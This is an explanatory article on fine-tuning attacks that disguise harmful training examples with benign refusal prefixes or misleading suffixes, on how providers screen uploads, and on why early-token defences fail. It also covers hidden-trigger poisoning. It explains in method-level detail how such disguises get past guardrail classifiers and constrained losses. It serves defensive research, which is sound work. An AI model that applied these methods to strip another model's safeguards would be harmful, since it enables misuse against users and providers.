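# Response adaptation attacks on fine-tuning: disguised harmful training examples and defences against them

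## Fine-tuning services and harmful training data

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to one job, such as answering a shop's customers or summarising legal files. Several AI companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains the model and hosts the result. These models have already gone through safety training, so they usually respond to dangerous requests with a refusal (a short reply declining to help), but fine-tuning can undo this.

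A customer who wants a model to stop refusing harmful requests can upload examples of such requests paired with harmful answers. Providers screen for such data, and researchers have proposed training methods that preserve the model's refusals. In a response adaptation attack, the customer tries to get around both defences by adding text before or after the harmful answer so that it appears safe. A benign prefix, often itself a refusal, defeats methods that protect only the first words of a response. A misleading suffix causes the classifier that screens the data to treat the example as safe. The harmful answer is unchanged, and the model still learns from it.

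### One upload, from file to finished model

Each training example is a short conversation. It often begins with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model), followed by a user's message and the response the customer wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50, so an ordinary upload can be very small.

A customer's log on OpenAI's forum, posted as *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, shows the order of events. The service validated the files in seven seconds, started the job three seconds later and produced a new model after about 47 minutes. Only then did it begin a moderation evaluation, a safety test of the finished model. (This job failed there, because of an internal error.)

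Providers screen data for harmful content before training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* gives the fullest description of this step. The company checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if anything exceeds a set severity level. Customers cannot change the thresholds. OpenAI also rejects files and, according to its *Vision fine-tuning* guide, scans images before training. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports an "unsafe training file" error on data that the customer describes as clean, and there is a complaint about a dataset blocked a month after the work of preparing it. These are only customers' accounts, but they suggest that tightening a screen to catch disguised examples will probably block more honest customers too.

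Research on this kind of screening mostly uses guardrail models, which are classifiers, usually language models themselves, that label a prompt and response as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian are two open families. A guardrail model's false-negative rate is the share of harmful examples that it labels safe. Experiments usually use rejection sampling, which here means dropping every example labelled unsafe and training on the rest. Microsoft's stated policy is stricter, since one sufficiently severe finding stops the job. If a guardrail model caught nearly all the examples in an entirely harmful upload, rejection sampling would still train on the few it missed, while Microsoft's policy should prevent any training on the upload.

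After training, OpenAI tests the fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and withholds it if harmful output exceeds an acceptable rate. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that check the use of deployed models for harmful content, without human review.

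### Services open in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which much of the early research used. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

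Microsoft still sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models. Its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists GPT-4.1 and, in private preview, GPT-5, along with open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b. In April, Microsoft (2026) extended training of o4-mini, a reasoning model, to customers in more regions. The safety policy described above names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, and it is unclear how far it applies to the open-weight models.

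AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and a range of Llama models as available for fine-tuning. The guide doesn't describe any data screening, though AWS may still do some. Google also lets customers tune its Gemini models, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes an evaluation after tuning that customers can turn on. Public documentation of safety checks is thus quite uneven, and outsiders have little basis for judging how any of these services would handle disguised harmful data.

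### What the customer controls and what the provider controls

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the threat model that later work largely follows. The attacker writes the whole dataset, including both prompts and responses. The provider chooses the training algorithm, runs it privately and keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The attacker can only send prompts to the resulting model. When Qi and colleagues tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only training setting they could change was the number of epochs, or passes through the data. Microsoft now also lets customers adjust the batch size (how many examples go into each update of the weights) and the learning rate (how large each update is).

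This gives an attacker much more power than a user of a finished chatbot has. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, works through the prompt alone. In fine-tuning, the attacker also writes the answer, and the provider's own training run adjusts the model's weights to produce it.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (Peng et al., 2025) describes the problem from the provider's side. The provider starts with a reference model, which is the safety-trained model before the customer's fine-tuning. It wants to return a tuned model that is just as safe, but it doesn't control what the customer uploads. The harmful share of the upload can range from 100%, for a malicious customer, to under 5%, for an honest customer with some bad examples in the file. Peng and colleagues test defences both with and without a trusted set of safe examples for the provider to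 mix in, because such a set costs money to build and can make a model refuse too much.

### The ordinary training loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the customer's responses become more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it minimises

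$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. The full training loss adds this up over all the examples. Prompt tokens serve as context and have no term of their own.

The formula uses only each token's probability, not its meaning, so it treats a word in a soup recipe and a word in instructions for a crime the same way. The harmful word can add more to the loss if the model considers it less likely. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, while a token at 0.001 adds about 6.9. Training also pushes harder to raise the unlikely token's raw score, which is its value before the model turns scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to that score is the probability minus one, or −0.1 for the likely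 token and −0.999 for the unlikely one. Safety training makes the opening of a harmful answer improbable, so ordinary fine-tuning pushes especially hard there, which is one reason some defences concentrate on the opening.

Many defences add a second quantity to the loss, the KL divergence. It measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another, in this case the tuned model's from that of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At position $t$ it is

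$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

with $v$ running over every token in the vocabulary. The value is zero when the two models agree. Suppose there were only two possible next tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a harmful answer, and that the reference model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A tuned model at 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of about 0.51. If tuning reverses the original odds, the figure is about 1.76. A penalty on this quantity therefore pulls the model back towards its old refusals, but it also resists whatever the customer legitimately wants to teach.

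Peng and colleagues show in their appendix that the divergence for a whole response is the sum of its expected values at each position. A defence can therefore weight the penalty more heavily at some positions than at others. The training-time defences differ mainly in where they put this weight.

### The 2023 finding

Qi and colleagues showed how little harmful data it takes. They drew 10, 50 or 100 examples from adversarial conversations that Anthropic had released, checked by hand that each was harmful, and trained two models on them for five epochs. They then gave the tuned models 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score.

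| Model | Before tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates on Llama-2. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training makes fairly shallow changes to a model. A policy brief on the experiments from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concludes that the tuning adds no new bad behaviour and mostly removes the safeguards against behaviour the model was already capable of. That seems right, since five updates are too few to teach a model much about hundreds of unrelated requests.

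Both models are now old, but Peng and colleagues found the same collapse in newer open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Screening tools performed poorly in 2023. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 21 of the 100 harmful answers, and two other public tools flagged 17 and 27. The check OpenAI used on fine-tuning data at the time flagged none. GPT-4, given the usage policy and a scoring guide, flagged all 100, so the examples were recognisably harmful and the other tools were weak. Guardrail models have since closed much of that gap. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the smallest Granite Guardian model missed 3% of a wholly harmful dataset. Screening this accurate gives attackers a reason to disguise their data.

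### Three kinds of risk

Peng and colleagues sort the dangers of customer data into three groups. The simplest, which they call vanilla harmful fine-tuning, uses harmful prompts with undisguised harmful responses. This group also includes harmless data that weakens a model's safety. Qi and colleagues had found that one epoch on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers rated most harmful from 5.5% to 31.8%. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports severe damage from a small selection of harmless examples. Screening for harmful content can't be expected to stop this, because the examples contain none.

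In prompt poisoning, the training data includes harmful responses only after prompts that contain a hidden trigger phrase, so the model learns to behave well unless someone uses the trigger. Qi and colleagues built such a model from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its answers received the worst score on 4.2% of ordinary test prompts and on 63.3% of the same prompts with the trigger added. A provider that tested it with only ordinary prompts would have found it nearly as safe as the original.

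Response adaptation adds a prefix or suffix to the harmful part of the response and leaves the prompt unchanged. It gets past guardrail models that give one verdict on the whole example before training, and penalties on the first few tokens during training. A model trained this way still gives harmful answers to ordinary harmful prompts, without a trigger. The tests that OpenAI and Microsoft run on finished models should therefore be more likely to catch response adaptation than a hidden trigger, at least if the judge reads past an opening refusal. Peng and colleagues did not include a release test in their experiments, so their results show what gets into the model but not whether a provider would have released it.

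### Datasets and scales

Most of the experiments on response adaptation train on PureBad, a set of only harmful examples. Peng and colleagues credit it to Qi and colleagues without giving its size. It is almost certainly the 100-example set from 2023. *Benign Samples Matter!* lists PureBad among training sets of 100 samples, and *Safe LoRA* (Hsu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on another defence, uses it with the same system prompt that Qi and colleagues wrote. Peng and colleagues' false-negative rates on it are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 examples. If so, false-negative rates of 3% and 18% mean that three and eighteen harmful examples get through, respectively. The 2023 results show that even ten harmful examples can do great damage.

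Two sets of harmful prompts serve as tests. Qi and colleagues built HEx-PHI from the uses prohibited in Meta's and OpenAI's policies. It has 330 prompts, 30 in each of 11 categories. AdvBench comes from a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues on attack prompts. The AdvBench percentages that Peng and colleagues report are consistent with a set of 520 prompts.

Results appear as safety scores or attack success rates. The safety score is the percentage of responses to harmful test prompts that a judge, often another language model, labels safe. The attack success rate is the percentage of those prompts that the model answers harmfully. When the judge sorts answers only into safe and harmful, the two add up to 100. Most of Peng and colleagues' tests use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that AWS currently tunes for customers. Its safety score on AdvBench was 90.19% before tuning and 3.27%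 after ordinary training on PureBad, which would correspond to attack success rates of 9.81% and 96.73%.

The rates that Qi and colleagues report are harder to convert because they count only answers with the worst score, 5, and leave out those that scored 4. How much safety a defence has restored also depends on the model's score before tuning. The same Llama model started at only 75.45% on HEx-PHI, so a defence that brings it back to 75% has restored about all of its original safety.

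## How defences protect the first tokens of a response

Ordinary fine-tuning has an especially large effect on the first few tokens of a harmful answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that a model's refusals depend mostly on those same tokens. Safety training changes how the model begins its answer to a harmful request but leaves most of what would follow unchanged, which they call shallow safety alignment. The paper follows up the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, which Xiangyu Qi also led.

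In an extreme case of shallow safety training, the probability of a harmful answer's first token falls to zero, but the model is still certain to finish the answer once that token is in place. The probability of the whole answer is the first token's probability multiplied by the probability of finishing from there. This product is zero, so the model passes any test that consists only of harmful questions. However, it will still give the entire answer if anything causes the response to begin with that first token.

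### The evidence for shallowness

Refusals usually begin with the same few words. On the HEx-PHI prompts, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

Qi and colleagues then tried such openings on base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but have had no safety training. Without one, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts. When they supplied the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on which of five openings they used. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. As in 2023, these rates count only answers with the judge's worst score. In ordinary text, the thing refused rarely follows a refusal, and base models have already learned this. Safety training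 can therefore achieve most of its effect just by making a model likely to begin with a refusal.

Measurements of KL divergence suggest that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. The researchers collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 prompts from a GPT-3.5 Turbo model whose safeguards they had removed. They then compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model with those of its base model at every position in these answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They also gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first tokens of a harmful answer to continue. Five tokens produced an attack success rate of 42.1%, and 40 tokens raised it only to 57.0%.

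The usual training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example responses have no reason to write one that begins harmfully and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and once the model reliably refuses, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so training can rarely penalise what comes after such a beginning.

Fine-tuning can quickly undo such a shallow change. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from 2023, in batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradient were largest at the first few response tokens, where the model's next-token probabilities also changed most.

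Harmless data produced a similar pattern. Ten steps of training on database queries raised the attack success rate to 13.6%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 14.9%. For dialogue summaries, the figures were 22.1% and 25.5%. The researchers hypothesise that the safety-trained model is likely to begin with a polite phrase, while the customer's examples go straight to the answer. They think this mismatch causes large updates to the opening tokens, which also disturb the refusals.

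### What later work confirmed and revised

Newer models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) measured how often several models still refused after being given the beginning of a harmful answer. With 25 tokens supplied, refusals on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, including in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens. The models' internal states still contained a clear signal that the text was harmful, so the problem seems to be more that this signal doesn't trigger a refusal than that the models can't detect harm. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow.

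Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for why safety training mainly affects the first tokens of a refusal. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model can continue it fairly confidently, and training changes little at tokens the model already expects. In two Llama base models, the probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the opening and settled at roughly 0.5. The paper's proof assumes probabilities close to 1, so it describes an idealised case. At 0.5, the training signal on a token's raw score is about half its maximum, so it is weaker later in a refusal but far from zero. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes this shallowness to weak training signals at later positions.

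Safety training can also affect later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how far training lowers the log probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with baseline training and 9.0 when the researchers presented the examples in a different order. A reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, so even baseline training affected tokens well past the opening. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence that stays high at later positions on harmful requests and low on general ones. Training on recovery examples, which show a model returning to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, also extends the effect to later tokens.

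The evidence is mixed for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on four such models' internal states at the first token of thinking. It predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the thinking. This fits the idea of an early decision, but one that lies in the internal state rather than the wording, since the first token alone predicted almost nothing. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a different pattern in some partially aligned reasoning models, where the internal signal for refusal lasted through most of the thinking and dropped sharply at the end. It is therefore unclear whether a defence for reasoning models should protect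 the start of the thinking, the end of it or the start of the answer.

The finding also applies only to models that generate text from left to right. For diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in other orders, *Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) proposes safety training that concentrates on the middle of the response.

### The constrained loss

If a model's safety depends on its first few tokens, keeping those tokens close to the reference model should preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a modified training loss. For each token in a training response, let

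$$d_t = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the token's log probability under the reference model minus its log probability under the model in training. This is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, and becomes negative as the tuned model learns the token. In place of the ordinary loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the token contributes

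$$\ell_t = \frac{2}{b_t} \log\left(1 + e^{b_t d_t}\right),$$

where $b_t$ is a positive number that the provider chooses for each position. Differentiating with respect to $d_t$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial d_t} = \frac{2}{b_t} \cdot \frac{b_t \, e^{b_t d_t}}{1 + e^{b_t d_t}} = 2\sigma(b_t d_t),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reference model never changes, so the weights affect $d_t$ only through the term $-\log \pi_\theta$. By the chain rule,

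$$\nabla_\theta \ell_t = 2\sigma(b_t d_t) \, \nabla_\theta \left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the ordinary loss. The constrained loss therefore multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by a weight, $2\sigma(b_t d_t)$. If the token is now $r$ times as likely as under the reference model, then $d_t = -\log r$, and the weight simplifies to

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r^{b_t}}.$$

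If a token has already become ten times as likely, $b = 2$ gives a weight of 2/101, so about 2% of the ordinary gradient remains and the token's probability almost stops rising. With $b = 0.1$, the weight is 2/2.26, so about 89% of the gradient remains and training continues nearly as usual. The table gives the remaining share of the gradient for this and other cases.

| Token's probability compared with the reference model | $b = 0.1$ | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 2$ |
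|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 times | 97% | 83% | 40% |
| 10 times | 89% | 48% | 2% |
| 100 times | 77% | 18% | 0.02% |

As $b$ approaches zero, the loss approaches the ordinary loss plus a constant. When $b$ is very large, a token adds almost nothing to the loss once it is likelier than under the reference model, so training barely raises its probability further. If a token becomes less likely than under the reference model, its weight rises above 1, towards a maximum of 2, and training pushes its probability back up more strongly than usual.

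The constraint limits relative changes in probability. A token that starts at a probability of 0.001 could become hundreds of times more likely, and a large $b$ prevents this. A token that starts at 0.9 can become at most 1.11 times as likely, and even with $b = 2$ its weight stays above 89%. The constraint should therefore hardly affect customers whose examples begin the way the model would have begun anyway.

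Qi and colleagues also derive the loss from an objective that rewards fitting the customer's data and subtracts $b_t$ times the KL divergence at each position. Others therefore describe the defence as a KL penalty on the first tokens, although the loss has no explicit KL term.

### Published settings and results

In the original paper, $b$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. The weaker constraint on the first token presumably gives customers some freedom in how answers begin. Strong protection ends after five tokens, so a longer benign prefix can defeat it.

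In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, Peng and colleagues give the first value as 0.2. At 0.2, a first token that had become ten times as likely would keep 77% of its gradient instead of 48%. They write that they ran each defence with the settings in its released code, so it is unclear whether 0.2 is an error in the text or the value they used.

Qi and colleagues tested the loss on three kinds of harmful fine-tuning from the 2023 study. They used 25 passes through the data for each of two kinds, the openly harmful examples and the obedient-identity data. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI.

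| Training data | Model | Before tuning | Ordinary loss | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Openly harmful examples | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 1.8% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples that teach an obedient identity | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Examples that teach an obedient identity | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 0% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
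| Hidden trigger, tested with the trigger | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Hidden trigger, tested with the trigger | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 1.8% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

These large improvements support the claim that the opening tokens have a causal effect on whether a model refuses. The models still refused most harmful requests, even though the loss barely constrains changes to later tokens.

The defence only slightly reduced performance on harmless tasks. Llama's scores for dialogue summaries and database queries were within two points of those after ordinary training. The largest drop was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where Llama's accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%, though Gemma's did not fall.

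The researchers also tried the same $b$ at every position on Llama. With 0.1 throughout, the attack success rate after openly harmful training was 86.2%, so the stronger constraint on the opening matters. With 2 throughout, the attack success rate fell to 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K was only 2.1%, far below the 25.5% before any tuning. With 0.5 throughout, the attack success rate on openly harmful data was 7.2%, fairly close to the result with the published schedule, and GSM8K accuracy was 34.8%. This setting did considerably worse against the hidden trigger, with an attack success rate of 24.3%. A provider could still reasonably consider it, since it doesn't assume that the danger is in the first five tokens.

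The defence also needs a learning-rate warmup. At the first update every weight equals 1, whatever the value of $b$, so the constraint has no effect until the model has begun to change. This is a serious gap because six ordinary updates can remove most of a model's safety. Qi and colleagues therefore raise the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. On openly harmful data, the constrained loss gave an attack success rate of 4.6% with the warmup and 29.1% without it. Warmup did not help the ordinary loss, which had a rate of 89.4% on the same data.

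On harmless data, learning-rate warmup could matter more than the constrained loss. After ordinary training on dialogue summaries, warmup cut the attack success rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the constrained loss without warmup left it at 23.1%. On database queries, either measure was enough alone. Warmup could therefore give honest customers' models much of the protection with almost no drop in performance.

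### Letting the reference model write the opening

A provider can also protect the opening at inference time, without changing how the model is trained. *No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which the reference model writes the first 15 tokens of every response, roughly one sentence. The tuned model then writes the rest, given the user's prompt and those tokens. If the reference model begins a refusal, the tuned model has to continue from it.

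In tests on Llama and Gemma models, this defence cut the success rates of two attacks from 37–73% to 10–17%, close to the rates before fine-tuning. Both attacks use only harmless-looking data to train a model to agree at the start of its answers. A separate attack in the same paper largely gets past the defence.

Its performance depends on what the tuned model does after a refusal has begun. The chance of a harmful answer is

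$$P(\text{harm}) = P(R)\,P(\text{harm} \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } R),$$

where $R$ means that the response opens with a refusal. The defence returns $P(R)$ to the reference model's value, but fine-tuning can still change the other probabilities. Kazdan and colleagues measured them for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which opened with a refusal on 90.67% of harmful prompts before tuning. After one of the harmless-data attacks, the tuned model gave harmful answers in 3% of cases when its response began with a refusal and 86.3% when it didn't. The formula then gives about 11%, which agrees with the measured results.

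The estimate is much higher for openly harmful training data. After one pass through 5,000 such examples, the same model gave harmful answers after 78% of refusal openings and 97.3% of other openings. With the reference model writing the opening, the formula predicts an attack success rate of about 80%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the tuned model responds to the reference model's refusals as it did to those in the measurement. But it suggests that providers should not rely on this defence unless they also screen out most openly harmful data.

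The method also requires the provider to keep the reference model running, and it could give a conversational opening sentence to a customer who wants only a database query. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) extends the safe model's influence to the whole response by mixing its token scores into those of the tuned model at every step. A small judge model picks the safest of several continuations. This avoids a sudden end to the protection, but both models have to run throughout.

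### Undisguised harmful data on other models

Peng and colleagues repeated the test of the constrained loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat and added a newer, smaller model. They trained both models on PureBad without disguising the harmful examples. The table gives safety scores.

| Model | Test prompts | Before tuning | Ordinary loss | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AdvBench | 99.81 | 3.27 | 95.38 |
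| Llama-2-7B-Chat | HEx-PHI | 97.27 | 12.73 | 86.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | AdvBench | 90.19 | 3.27 | 51.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | HEx-PHI | 75.45 | 4.85 | 35.76 |

The Llama-2 results broadly confirm the original ones. A HEx-PHI score of 86.67 means that 13.3% of responses were unsafe, compared with an attack success rate of 4.6% in the original paper. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because the original paper counted only the worst answers as successful attacks.

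On the smaller model the defence recovered only about half of the lost safety. Rejection sampling with a Granite Guardian model gave a much better AdvBench score of 79.23. Peng and colleagues propose that the defence recovered so little because the right values of $b$ differ between models, and the original paper gives values for two models without saying how to choose them for others. They take the better result on Llama-2 as confirmation, but it is weak evidence because the two models also differ in size, generation and initial safety. A search over values of $b$ on the smaller model would test the explanation more directly, but they do not report one. Warmup could be another factor, given how much it mattered in the original experiments.

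The constrained loss worked less well on mixed data. When PureBad examples made up 5% of a GSM8K training set, it left the small model with an AdvBench safety score of 0.96, compared with 4.23 after ordinary training. GSM8K accuracy was 12.36%, compared with 32.98%. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor maths to the heavy constraint on the first tokens, but they don't explain the low safety score. The larger dataset probably meant many more updates, which would have let the model's predictions for the loosely constrained later tokens change more.

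Trusted safe examples helped a great deal. When the provider added them to an entirely harmful upload, the constrained loss reached 98.85 on AdvBench, compared with 68.65 for ordinary training on the same mixture. In a mixture of nine parts GSM8K, one part PureBad and one part safe data, the constrained loss scored 77.50. However, accuracy on GSM8K was only 7.96%, so the defence was a poor choice, at least on this model, for an honest customer with a maths task.

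The later paper *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects tokens by their importance to safety instead of their position. Its method identifies these tokens by comparing their probabilities under a safety-trained model and its base model, then constrains them most strongly. The paper reports attack success rates of 5.75–9.27% on one set of harmful prompts and 13.5–29.5% on another, in tests with up to 10% harmful data on four models, including Llama-3.2-1B.

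## How a benign prefix defeats early-token defences

The constrained loss and the opening written by the reference model both depend on the assumption that a response that begins with a refusal will go on to refuse. This is nearly always true of a safety-trained model, but a customer can make it false by putting a refusal at the start of every harmful training answer. The tuned model then learns to refuse and answer anyway. A defence that protects only the opening preserves the refusal, which the customer had no need to change.

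### One disguised example, token by token

The table shows how the constrained loss, under the published settings, treats each part of a training response that begins with a 20-token refusal and then answers a harmful request. The probabilities are invented. The last column is one minus the probability, which is how strongly the first update pushes up the token's raw score.

| Tokens | Content | Constraint $b$ | Probability under the reference model | Initial push |
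|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2–5 | Refusal | 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 6–20 | Refusal | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 21 | Start of the harmful answer | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 22 onwards | Rest of the harmful answer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first five tokens of the customer's text are close to what the reference model would have generated, so the gradient there is already tiny and the penalty has almost nothing to counteract.

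The important change happens at token 21, where the reference model would normally explain the refusal, suggest something safer or stop. The harmful token is therefore very unlikely, and training pushes hard to raise its probability. Under the strong constraint, that probability would stay at about 1%. Under the weak constraint, the token still keeps 70% of its gradient when its probability reaches 50%.

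Lyu and colleagues found that once a harmful answer is under way, base models continue it about as confidently as they continue a refusal. The customer therefore probably has to teach the model mainly to switch from refusing to answering, and much less about how to continue the answer.

The prefix also changes the context in which the model learns the harmful text. In an undisguised example, that text follows a harmful opening. The constraint makes such openings rare, so the tuned model seldom uses what it learned about the later tokens. In a disguised example, the harmful text follows a refusal. The protected model begins its answers to harmful prompts with a refusal too, so the defence creates the context in which the customer trained the model to produce harmful text.

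This works only if the prefix is longer than the protected window. If the refusal ended after three tokens, the harmful answer would begin under the strong constraint. But the window is only five tokens, or a few words, and an ordinary refusal sentence is longer.

### Two routes to a harmful answer

The formula from Kazdan and colleagues in the previous section separates harmful answers that follow an opening refusal from those that don't. It shows why a defence can work well against one attack and do nothing against another. Suppose that an untuned model opens with a refusal on 90% of harmful prompts, and that it gives a harmful answer after 3% of those refusals and 90% of other openings. The overall chance of a harmful answer is

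$$0.90 \times 0.03 + 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.117,$$

or about 12%. Most of this comes from the few responses that don't open with a refusal.

Now suppose that fine-tuning raises the chance of harm after a refusal from 3% to 65% and changes nothing else. The total becomes

$$0.90 \times 0.65 + 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.675,$$

or about 68%, although the model opens with a refusal as often as before. An attack could also work by making refusals rare. The table compares the two, and the last column gives the result if the provider could force a refusal opening on every harmful prompt.

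| Model | Opens with a refusal | Harm after a refusal | Harm after other openings | Harm overall | Harm with a forced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% | 3% | 90% | 12% | 3% |
| Refusals made rare | 10% | 3% | 90% | 81% | 3% |
| Refusals no longer followed through | 90% | 65% | 90% | 68% | 65% |

Forcing a refusal at the start of the answer nearly eliminates the harm when the attack has only made refusals rarer. When the attack has changed what follows a refusal, 65% of answers are still harmful. To force refusals only on harmful prompts, a provider would have to detect them perfectly, so in practice it would more likely let the reference model write the opening of each answer. That would bring the share of refusal openings back to 90%. Harm would fall from 81% to 12% in the middle row and stay at 68% in the bottom row.

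By the same calculation, harm after a refusal adds more to the total when a model refuses reliably. If 90% of responses open with a refusal, each extra 10 points of harm after a refusal add 9 points to the total. If only half do, they add 5. An early-token defence keeps the share of refusal openings high, which makes this kind of attack more effective. That high share could also mislead a provider that tests the finished model by looking for refusal phrases at the start of its answers, because the models in the top and bottom rows would get the same result.

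### A direct test of the constrained loss

Peng and colleagues put a benign prefix before every harmful response in PureBad and trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the result. The table gives safety scores with and without the prefix.

| Training data | Test prompts | Ordinary loss | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PureBad | HEx-PHI | 4.85 | 35.76 |
| PureBad | AdvBench | 3.27 | 51.54 |
| PureBad with a benign prefix | HEx-PHI | 4.55 | 5.76 |
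| PureBad with a benign prefix | AdvBench | 3.65 | 0.96 |

With the prefix, the constrained loss was no better overall than the ordinary loss, which has no defence. It produced 19 safe responses to the 330 HEx-PHI prompts, compared with 15 for the ordinary loss, and 5 on AdvBench, compared with 19. A method that weights each part of the response by its estimated safety prevented this damage on the same data. Its responses were safe 78.18% of the time on HEx-PHI and 91.92% on AdvBench, slightly above the untuned model.

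Under the ordinary loss, training with the benign prefix made the model about as unsafe as training without it. The model also remained about as capable. After training with the constrained loss, it scored 46.98% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 47.54% before any tuning.

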